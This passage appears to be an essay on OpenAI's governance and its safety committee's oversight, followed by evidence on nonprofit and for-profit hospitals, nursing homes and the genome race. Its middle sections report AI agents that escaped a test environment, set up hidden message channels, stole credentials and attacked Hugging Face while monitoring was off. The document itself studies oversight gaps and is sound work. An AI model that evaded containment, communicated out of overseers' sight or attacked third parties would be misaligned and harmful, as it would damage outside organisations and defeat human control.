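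Toner gave her own examples in 2024, saying that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts can be reconciled, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety can't supervise it, even if no particular product worries them.

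### Why the dismissal didn't hold

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overturned their decision. They agreed to reinstate him because nearly everything that made OpenAI valuable could move to Microsoft, which owned the computers, had a licence to OpenAI's models and was offering to hire the staff. If the staff had left, the charity would have kept its name, its patents and its claim on the company's profits, but the company would have had hardly any employees.

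The staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Many employees probably admired Altman or disliked how the board had treated him, but the sale gave even those who were indifferent a reason to sign.

According to the staff's letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They could be right in principle, since a charity that exists to make AI safe may have to close a company that makes it dangerous. But closing OpenAI would have sent the same researchers to Microsoft to build the same models without a charity overseeing them. The staff knew that a director who feared careless development had little reason to prefer that outcome.

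The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is a useful comparison with OpenAI because a foundation controls it. In October 2025 the foundation disagreed with the company's independent directors, and seven of them, including the chairman, agreed to leave. The foundation prevailed because the factories and drug patents stayed with the company. By contrast, an AI lab's most important assets are people, who can resign, and computers, which it often rents.

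The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They hadn't prepared the staff or Microsoft for it, and when employees asked what Altman had done, they gave no examples. With a detailed explanation they might have kept enough people to run the company. But even if the board had prepared well, Microsoft, the company's supplier, would have had strong reasons to hire the staff. A threat by 95% of employees to leave could probably have defeated an ordinary company's board too, so the episode shows a weakness of boards at AI labs in general, which nonprofit control did not fix.

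Public Citizen, a consumer group, drew a stronger conclusion in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. It told the two attorneys general that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal powers. That fits the five days well, but it fits less well with 2025, when the attorneys general used the nonprofit's legal position to stop the company from leaving the nonprofit's control.

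It is unclear whether the same thing would happen today. OpenAI now rents computers from several suppliers, so no single company could take in its staff and computing as easily as Microsoft could in 2023. On the other hand, the staff own shares worth far more than in 2023, with no cap on the returns. The board has also lost some legal power. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit used to control the management of the whole business. It now controls safety decisions and the choice of the company's directors.

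Shareholders can remove those directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, shareholders are unlikely for now to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. Those other than the Foundation held about 74% of the company after the restructuring, including Microsoft's 27%, so they would need Microsoft and nearly all the others to reach two-thirds. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

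### What the safety committee may do

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it dissolved its Superalignment team. Altman was one of the first members but left in September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman. The other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

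When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised two states that it would maintain the existing practice of its safety and security committee. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee under the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee oversees both the development and release of models. On safety and security matters, its members and the company's board must consider only the mission.

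The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes every test in OpenAI's safety framework. For example, if the framework allows the release of any model below a certain level of hacking ability and a new model falls just below it, the committee can still block the release because it doubts the test or has seen something the rules don't cover.

Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive, including any information about safety. This only partly addresses the old board's complaint that it had to rely on what the chief executive chose to tell it, because a warning may never reach the company's directors.

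It is unclear how far the approval right extends. OpenAI has not published the contract that grants it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, although California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract. OpenAI has also not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a model obviously does. Continuing a test after something odd happens should also count, but an engineer might treat that decision as routine.

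### Two delays and no pushback

Kolter testified about the committee's record at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

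Kolter's testimony about an informal delay is the best evidence that nonprofit control has affected what OpenAI does. He was under oath, and the coalition that reported his testimony is among OpenAI's sharpest critics. An informal delay may also be a sign of the committee's strength, because a company that expects hard questions from a committee will prepare answers in advance, and few disputes will come to a vote.

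But Kolter didn't say which models the committee had delayed, for how long, or why. The public doesn't know, for example, whether the committee asked for the extra tests that delayed gpt-oss in 2025. Delaying a minor model by a week costs OpenAI very little, but delaying its best model by three months while Anthropic and Google launched theirs could cost it billions of dollars. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

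The power to delay a model is nevertheless easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive. During a delay, employees keep their jobs and shares, Microsoft keeps its product, and everyone expects the model to come out eventually. Employees are unlikely to resign en masse over a few more weeks of testing. The committee can restrain the company in small ways that the 2023 board never tried.

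### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole passwords and other credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain update, told KQED that this was the first very big example of such a system harming a third party.

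The update draws its timeline from OpenAI's technical report, a separate investigation that OpenAI commissioned, and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start using an improvised message board | A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continues | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
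| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI repaired the server, which happened to wipe the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | The agents soon found another way to communicate |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly | OpenAI then realised that its own models were responsible |
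| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | It said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation |

OpenAI's statement of 21 July came ten weeks after the first messages. The update found no public evidence of whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier warnings. Either it had heard and let the tests go on, or nobody had asked it to decide anything, which made its right to approve safety decisions useless.

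A committee of part-time directors cannot watch every experiment at a company of OpenAI's size. But it can require staff to halt a test until somebody senior has investigated certain events, such as agents crashing a server or contacting one another without permission. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run during the tests in question. A safety committee exists to settle policies such as whether to test dangerous models without this monitoring.

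OpenAI slowed down afterwards. On 18 August it said that a significant number of training and testing jobs involving Astra would stay paused until they met stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra that autumn. The pause probably delayed OpenAI somewhat in a close race, so it counts as restraint. But OpenAI announced the pause as the company's decision and has not said whether the committee asked for it. An ordinary company might well have paused too, since OpenAI had by then attacked another company's systems and a coalition of 15 states was demanding an explanation, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

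### The same people on both boards

When the attack happened, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. On the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY were joining both boards. Both banks are large OpenAI customers. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors were then supervising a company they also helped to run.

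*Not For Private Gain* counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that other critics published a year after the restructuring, also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide what independence means.

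Directors who sit on both the nonprofit and company boards know the business and don't have to wait for the company to brief them. Sharing directors also makes open conflict between the boards much less likely, which investors presumably appreciate after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023. The drawback is that the two boards can hardly disagree, because a director who has approved a product launch on one board can't review it independently on the other.

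Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the extra shares promised to the Foundation if the share price rises tenfold could also bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members gain nothing personally from those shares, but they may still find it hard to ignore money that could pay for medical research.

### Who works for the committee?

The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about how much it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Kolter's committee could therefore have its own engineers, with access to the company's systems and logs, if the board insisted.

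There was no public sign of any such staff by September 2026. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to run its grant programmes, and it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have been thinking of the committee, but the description is odd because the nonprofit's main legal power over the company concerns safety.

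The nonprofit's board makes the final decisions about resources, so a shortage of staff would be the board's choice. To prevent one, nine of its directors would have had to demand that the company, which they also govern, pay for staff to monitor it.

The committee also depends for information on the company's own safety staff, many of whom have left. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, the last being Preparedness, shortly before the attack. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. Such reorganisations make it harder for a part-time director to know whom to ask, though counting dissolved teams exaggerates the loss, since a company can keep a team's members on the same work elsewhere.

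### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop the method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He had been one of the first trustees of the body that elects directors at Anthropic, a rival lab.

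Christiano took the job without softening his views. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that people could lose control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly in the near future. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. When it announced his appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said it was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer but cannot vote.

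His appointment brought the number of directors who serve only the nonprofit to two out of eleven. OpenAI had promised to reach two within a year of the restructuring, and did so with about six weeks to spare. The Delaware Department of Justice asked only for two such directors, but the California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. That could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to give up a seat on the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a newcomer did. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though only just.

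Christiano also kept his post as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not work there on matters involving OpenAI or on any model evaluations. OpenAI now has one of the few people who know enough about the technology to question its engineers, but he can no longer help the government test models.

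### An out-of-date rulebook

OpenAI's safety framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year. Seventeen months later, the framework still described the company as it was before the restructuring and did not mention the committee's right to stop a release that the framework would allow.

A more serious gap was that the 2025 framework set no safeguards for the most dangerous models, those that reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached that level, but Astra did so first, in cybersecurity. OpenAI listed protections for Astra, including isolated test environments and tighter control of its weights, and promised to update the framework. Those measures may have been good, but a company that writes the rules for a model after building it will be tempted to write rules that the model can meet.

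In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it much weaker. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, whereas the older one also covers models in use inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside advice, while the older one commits it to working with outside testers. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but the older one's stricter promises carry no penalty.

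### The same trouble at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and a similar case at Meta became public a few days later. Neither company has a nonprofit parent. In both cases a faulty set-up, which *Not For Private Gain* attributes to an outside contractor, had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke out by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and they coordinated on a scale that the other companies did not report. OpenAI also had weeks of warning.

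Three labs with different legal forms had the same kind of accident in one summer. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to keep those models in check. One incident per company is not enough to rank them. But if nonprofit oversight made labs much more careful when running dangerous tests, the worst case would be unlikely to come from the lab that had it.

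### The missing report

OpenAI promised the attorneys general a yearly public report on its mission. This goes further than Delaware law, which requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years. The public report would be the natural place to explain what the safety committee did in 2026.

OpenAI had not published such a report by September, and none is known to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date, but the first year ended on 28 October 2026. OpenAI will have a good deal of freedom over the contents of any report, because a public benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to include (Claims Journal, 2026).

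Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to state when the committee learned of each incident, how many staff the committee has and when it has delayed a model. It also asked whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival. OpenAI could answer all of this without revealing how its models work. The coalition reviewed OpenAI's 20 commitments to the two states and found no proven breach, but listed three as potentially broken: putting the mission first on safety, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It could only presume that OpenAI had complied with eight others.

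### California takes the Foundation to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

The attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with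 blog posts, other public material and heavily edited messages.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It pointed out that it had published a technical report, paid for an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has a point about the other labs, and its reports on the attack are unusually detailed and the source of much of what its critics know. But a detailed account of one attack doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI withheld information about dozens of other incidents.

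Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply to any business. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. If it counted each of the more than 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, the maximum would be about $43 million. Even that would be trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

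The attorney general named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, treating the Foundation as one of the parties responsible for the danger. A year earlier, his office had accepted the Foundation's control of the company as a safeguard for the public.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how the assessors can talk to employees, settle disputes and publish what they find. If the assessors report to the committee, they could provide the technical scrutiny it seems to lack. But OpenAI invited them, and a future management could end the arrangement more easily than it could abolish a committee that two states have written into their agreements.

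### A working brake, or one with nobody to pull it?

On a more favourable reading, the committee works, but outsiders seldom see this because most matters are settled before they become disputes. Kolter's testimony supports this reading, as does Christiano's appointment, since a company that wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to choose someone who says the company is on a dangerous course. There may also be good reasons to keep the committee's decisions secret, because explaining why it delayed a model could reveal to attackers what the model can do.

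On a less favourable reading, the committee has large powers but too few people to use them. Its known successes all concern releases, when the company must bring it a finished model and wait for an answer. The Hugging Face attack happened earlier, during testing, when the company didn't need the committee's approval. To intervene during testing, the committee would need staff who see warnings as they come in and can take them to a director who doesn't answer to the company. There is no public evidence that it had such staff or a rule requiring such reports.

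Each reading fits a different stage of the work. The committee probably slows some releases, and has probably delayed at least two models. For training and internal testing, the evidence favours the second reading, and this stage matters more as unreleased models become able to cause harm on their own. The gap in oversight may have narrowed since September, with Christiano on the committee and outside assessors on site.

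Nobody has yet seen the committee impose a long delay on a valuable model while a rival was ahead. If it did, management could complain, but the directors of both boards would have to choose between the committee and their investors, and employees could again threaten to leave. The lawsuit may show sooner how the committee behaved in 2026, because Bonta's lawyers can ask for its minutes.

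## What do hospitals, nursing homes and the genome race show?

OpenAI is the only leading AI lab under a nonprofit's control, so researchers can't use its record to separate the effect of that control from the effects of everything else about the company. Health care offers far more cases. In the United States, charities, companies and governments run thousands of hospitals and nursing homes that do much the same work, often in the same town. Their patients can rarely judge the care they get, and in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nonprofits skimp less than companies under those conditions.

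### A windfall for Californian hospitals

In 1990 California created a programme of extra payments to hospitals that treated many poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Duggan used the programme to test whether nonprofit hospitals respond to financial incentives as for-profit ones do. He followed 397 general hospitals from 1987 to 1995.

A hospital received extra money only if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Hospitals that met this threshold received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by admitting a few more poor patients. Medicaid patients had become profitable, but uninsured patients still cost more than they brought in.

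Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals reacted in almost the same way. They drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals and left the uninsured there. Public hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from over 42% to 29% in five years, and their share of the uninsured rose from 38% to 48%.

Duggan also found that for every $100 from the programme, net worth rose by $85 at nonprofits and $100 at for-profits, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kept most of the money as financial assets, and neither measurably increased spending on care or equipment. Public hospitals gained almost nothing, because local governments cut their subsidies by about as much as the programme paid.

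These results count against the idea that a ban on payouts makes managers less interested in profit. But they come from one state, and how hospitals responded to a payment is only indirect evidence of how carefully each kind treats its patients. Duggan also points out that nonprofit hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most charities. That makes them a poor comparison for EleutherAI and a better one for OpenAI, which relies on sales and investment.

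### For-profit neighbours

A hospital can't easily turn away unprofitable patients, but it can avoid some of them by not opening a psychiatric emergency unit. In *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, Horwitz and Nichols (2007) studied 45 services at American urban hospitals from 1988 to 2005 to see whether nonprofits offered different services in markets where for-profit hospitals had more than a 15% share than in markets where for-profits had less than 10%.

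| Service | Usual profitability | Change in a nonprofit's likelihood of offering it where for-profits are common |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | High | +5.8 percentage points |
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 points |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 points |

Home health care is a useful check because its profitability changed. It was very profitable from about 1993 to 1997, and in those years nonprofits with many for-profit rivals were more likely than other nonprofits to offer it. When the federal government cut payments for it, those same nonprofits also withdrew from it faster.

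The likely explanation is that a nonprofit hospital uses its profits from heart surgery to pay for services that lose money. If a for-profit rival takes some of the heart patients, the nonprofit has to earn more elsewhere or close some services. It then acts more like a for-profit hospital, even though its managers' goals haven't changed.

The study's main weakness is that companies choose where to open hospitals and may prefer places with more demand for profitable services. Horwitz and Nichols adjusted for local age, income, education and much else, but found only weak confirmation when they compared the same cities over time. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found the pattern in rural hospitals too, and *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2000) concluded from the Californian data that for-profit competition makes nonprofits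 more profit-oriented.

Nonprofit hospitals still differ somewhat from for-profit ones when the two compete. Horwitz and Nichols later studied 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019, according to Healthcare Dive. Compared with similar for-profit hospitals, services that tend to lose money were 6.2 percentage points more common at nonprofits and 9 points more common at government hospitals. Nonprofits with many for-profit rivals still leaned towards the profitable services.

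### Hospitals that changed hands

Hospitals that switch from nonprofit to for-profit status are the nearest medical equivalent of OpenAI's changes in corporate structure. Comparing a hospital with its own past also removes differences in location. In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) used elderly patients' records to study 133 government and nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1984 and 1995.

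Patients admitted one or two years after a hospital converted to for-profit status were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients admitted at least five years before the conversion. From the third year on, the death rate was back to its earlier level. Staffing was lowest in the first two years, and profit margins rose. Hospitals that converted away from for-profit status had no such rise in deaths.

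Picone and colleagues argued that profit-seeking owners cut quality where outsiders find it hard to monitor. People notice deaths on the ward, but few will trace a death eight months later to a missing prescription at discharge. The results fit this argument, since the increase in deaths within 30 days of admission was too small to rule out chance.

The 9-point figure is imprecise because only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions in the sample fell in the one or two years after a conversion to for-profit status. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points.

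Later studies found less evidence of harm. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) found no effect on deaths in hospital but more complications from pneumonia. In 2014 Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 converting hospitals with 631 similar ones that had not converted. Finances improved after conversion, but measures of care and death rates changed no more than at the other hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). Ashish Jha, the study's senior author, told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that legal status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care. Joynt's study probably deserves more weight than Picone's because it covered more conversions and more recent ones, but hospitals choose to convert, and matching can't remove every difference between those that do and those that don't.

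The evidence of harm is stronger when governments give up hospitals. Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Privatization*, compared 258 American public hospitals that passed to private control between 2000 and 2018 with hospitals that stayed public. They estimate that privatisation led to about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period and saved local governments $694 million annually. The privatised hospitals also treated nearly 15% fewer Medicaid patients. Governments tend to privatise hospitals that are losing money, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a review of 13 studies from several rich countries also found that care typically got worse after privatisation.

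The "private" category in the American study includes nonprofits, so the results provide little evidence about a charity that becomes a company. They are more relevant to public AI consortia, such as the one behind Apertus, because they suggest that the difference between public and private may matter more than the difference between charities and companies.

Recent comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals show a mixed pattern that recalls Picone's argument. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of heart attack patients died in hospital at for-profits and 6.53% at nonprofits, but more of the for-profits' patients had to return within 30 days. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits.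 Neither study can rule out that the hospitals differ in ways unrelated to ownership.

### Nursing homes

Nursing home residents may be frail, confused and unable to leave, and their relatives see only a small part of the care. If nonprofit status protects people who can't judge what they are getting, it should protect these residents.

In 2009 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published the best-known review comparing nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes, by Vikram Comondore and colleagues. It covered 82 studies. In 40 of these, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofits, and in three every one favoured for-profits. The rest had mixed results or no clear difference. When the reviewers pooled the figures, nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when nobody turns a bedridden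 person often enough. Nonprofits also seemed to use fewer physical restraints and break fewer rules, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Nearly all these studies were observational, so healthier or better-off residents might have explained part of the gap. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (2016) examines this problem and describes two studies of almost 14,000 American homes that used distance to approximate random assignment. People usually choose a home near them, and living closer to a nonprofit one has little to do with how ill they are. The study of short-stay patients found that those in nonprofit homes returned to hospital less often and recovered more of their mobility.

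The same essay reports that nursing homes in the United States and Sweden got worse on some measures after becoming for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but they had started improving before they converted. Their new legal form can't explain those early gains, which probably came from the managers or their plans.

More recent English figures are consistent with the older review. According to *Resident funding and care home quality*, homes run by charities and other nonprofits were 1.35 times as likely as for-profit homes to have one of the two best inspection ratings, and council-run homes were 2.18 times as likely. These are again adjusted comparisons of existing homes, and inspection ratings are only a rough measure of daily care.

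In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) used private equity buyouts to study what happens when the profit motive gets stronger. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. The study covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes.

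In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by about 2% after a takeover. But the new owners admitted healthier patients, so this comparison understated the harm. When the researchers used distance to correct for this, the increase was 11%, or 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. Frontline nursing assistants spent 3% less time with each patient, and interest payments more than tripled.

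This study covered only people in for-profit homes, so it can't show what nonprofit status does, though it does show that for-profit owners differ a good deal. Private equity firms also chose which homes to buy, and the correction for distance doesn't account for that. There is still little research on the subject. Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Care or Profit?*, searched for studies of private equity in American nursing homes since 2000 and found only 12 that met their criteria.

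A charity may know the evidence and still be unable to act on it. St. Ignatius, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, sold its nursing home to a company because the home was losing money. The nonprofit's chief executive told Fortune (2024) that the board knew the research on quality and had worried about the sale, but needed to protect its other services for poor elderly people.

### The public genome project and Celera

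The Human Genome Project is the closest parallel to a public AI consortium racing a company. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of it, and laboratories in six countries eventually took part.

From 1991, the Human Genome Project's American funders gave laboratories six months to release their data, according to a policy statement from the National Human Genome Research Institute (2003). In February 1996, the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put every assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 DNA letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours, for anyone to use. A second meeting a year later reaffirmed the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*.

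*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of DNA sequence data to biologists who studied a tiny worm. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the practice to the Human Genome Project. It served practical as well as idealistic purposes, because laboratories could see who had done what and catch one another's mistakes. By early 1998, the funders' formal policies required daily release.

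That May the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the leading sequencing machines, announced the company that became Celera. The company planned to read the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget and sell access to the results. The subsidiary also kept selling its machines to the public laboratories, much as Nvidia now sells chips to both charities and companies.

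The public laboratories cut DNA into pieces about 150,000 letters long, worked out where each piece belonged, and then broke up each piece and read it. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to fit tens of millions of fragments together by their overlaps. This was faster, but it was riskier because the genome is full of repeated passages that seem to fit in many places.

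The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding within days of Venter's announcement, and the public project soon rewrote its timetable:

| Date | The public project's plan or result |
|---|---|
| Before May 1998 | Finished sequence by 2005 |
| September 1998 | Rough draft by the end of 2001, finished sequence by 2003 |
| March 1999 | Rough draft by spring 2000 |
| June 2000 | Joint announcement of drafts with Celera at the White House |
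| April 2003 | Finished sequence |

The public genome project kept its method but no longer insisted on finishing each region to a high standard before moving on. It aimed first for a draft of about 90% of the genome, with gaps and errors to fix later, and gave most of the work to five large centres. Sulston and Waterston had proposed a quicker, rougher approach years earlier, but the funders accepted it only once they had a rival in Celera.

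The Bermuda rules stayed in force throughout, even though they helped the public project's rival, Celera. Celera could download the public data every day, while public researchers had no free use of Celera's. In the genome Celera published in 2001, its own readings covered the sequence about five times over, and the public data covered it nearly another three times. Gan's model suggests the same will happen to one open lab among secretive ones. The public project could tolerate this because it mainly wanted the sequence to be free for everyone, which it could achieve without finishing first.

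### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera let academics look at its data for free but limited how much they could download and barred them from passing it on. Companies had to pay. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of them.

In "Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation" (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with more than 26,000 other genes, counting the later scientific papers and genetic tests for each. Celera's genes had 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development, even though the company's restrictions on them had lasted two years at most. By the end of her study, about 3% of Celera's genes had led to a genetic test, compared with more than 5% of the genes that entered the public domain in 2001.

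Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, Williams also followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased once it became public. Her figures can't show how much research the world lost overall, because some scientists may have worked on a public gene instead. They also leave out any benefit from Celera speeding up the public project.

Williams and Bhaven Sampat later found that gene patents had no comparable effect on subsequent research. One possible reason is that a patent must describe the invention publicly, while Celera controlled access by contract. The terms on which researchers could see and share the data may have mattered more than who owned the rights.

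### How far this applies to AI

In hospitals, competition narrowed the difference between nonprofits and companies, and in the genome race it made a public project more like its rival. An AI charity would probably come under the same pressure if companies took its customers or threatened to make its work irrelevant. Work that earns nothing and that outsiders don't see, such as slow safety testing, would suffer first. The hospital evidence suggests that the charity would still differ somewhat from companies, especially if it had other funding.

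The genome project's disclosure rules are a more encouraging precedent. They were precise, the funders could enforce them, and anyone could check the database for compliance. OpenAI's early promise to "strongly encourage" publication had none of these advantages. A funder of open AI could copy the Bermuda rules by requiring a lab to publish its data, code and snapshots on fixed dates. Williams's results suggest this would produce more research, though in AI some of that research would make rivals' models more capable.

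Disclosure does less to improve the behavior of the organization that discloses. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that families choosing a nursing home respond weakly or not at all to official quality ratings. People who only want a good chatbot may respond even less to the results of an AI lab's safety tests.

Health care is a much worse guide to catastrophic risk. A badly run nursing home harms its own residents, and inspectors can find out and close it, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never used it. The genome project published a rough draft in 2000 and corrected it by 2003, but a lab that releases a model's weights before finishing its tests can't take them back.

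The numbers of AI labs and accidents are also far too small for a similar comparison. Gupta and colleagues had millions of patients and a common outcome. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance of a severe accident each year and nonprofit control would halve it. A standard statistical test would need a combined total of about 2,300 years of operation from each kind of lab to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take ten companies and ten nonprofits 230 years.

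Near misses, such as the losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, are more common, so researchers could count them. If every lab reported these events under the same definition, along with how many tests it ran, researchers could start comparing labs by legal form within a few years. At first, though, a lab that watched its agents closely would look worse than one that didn't.
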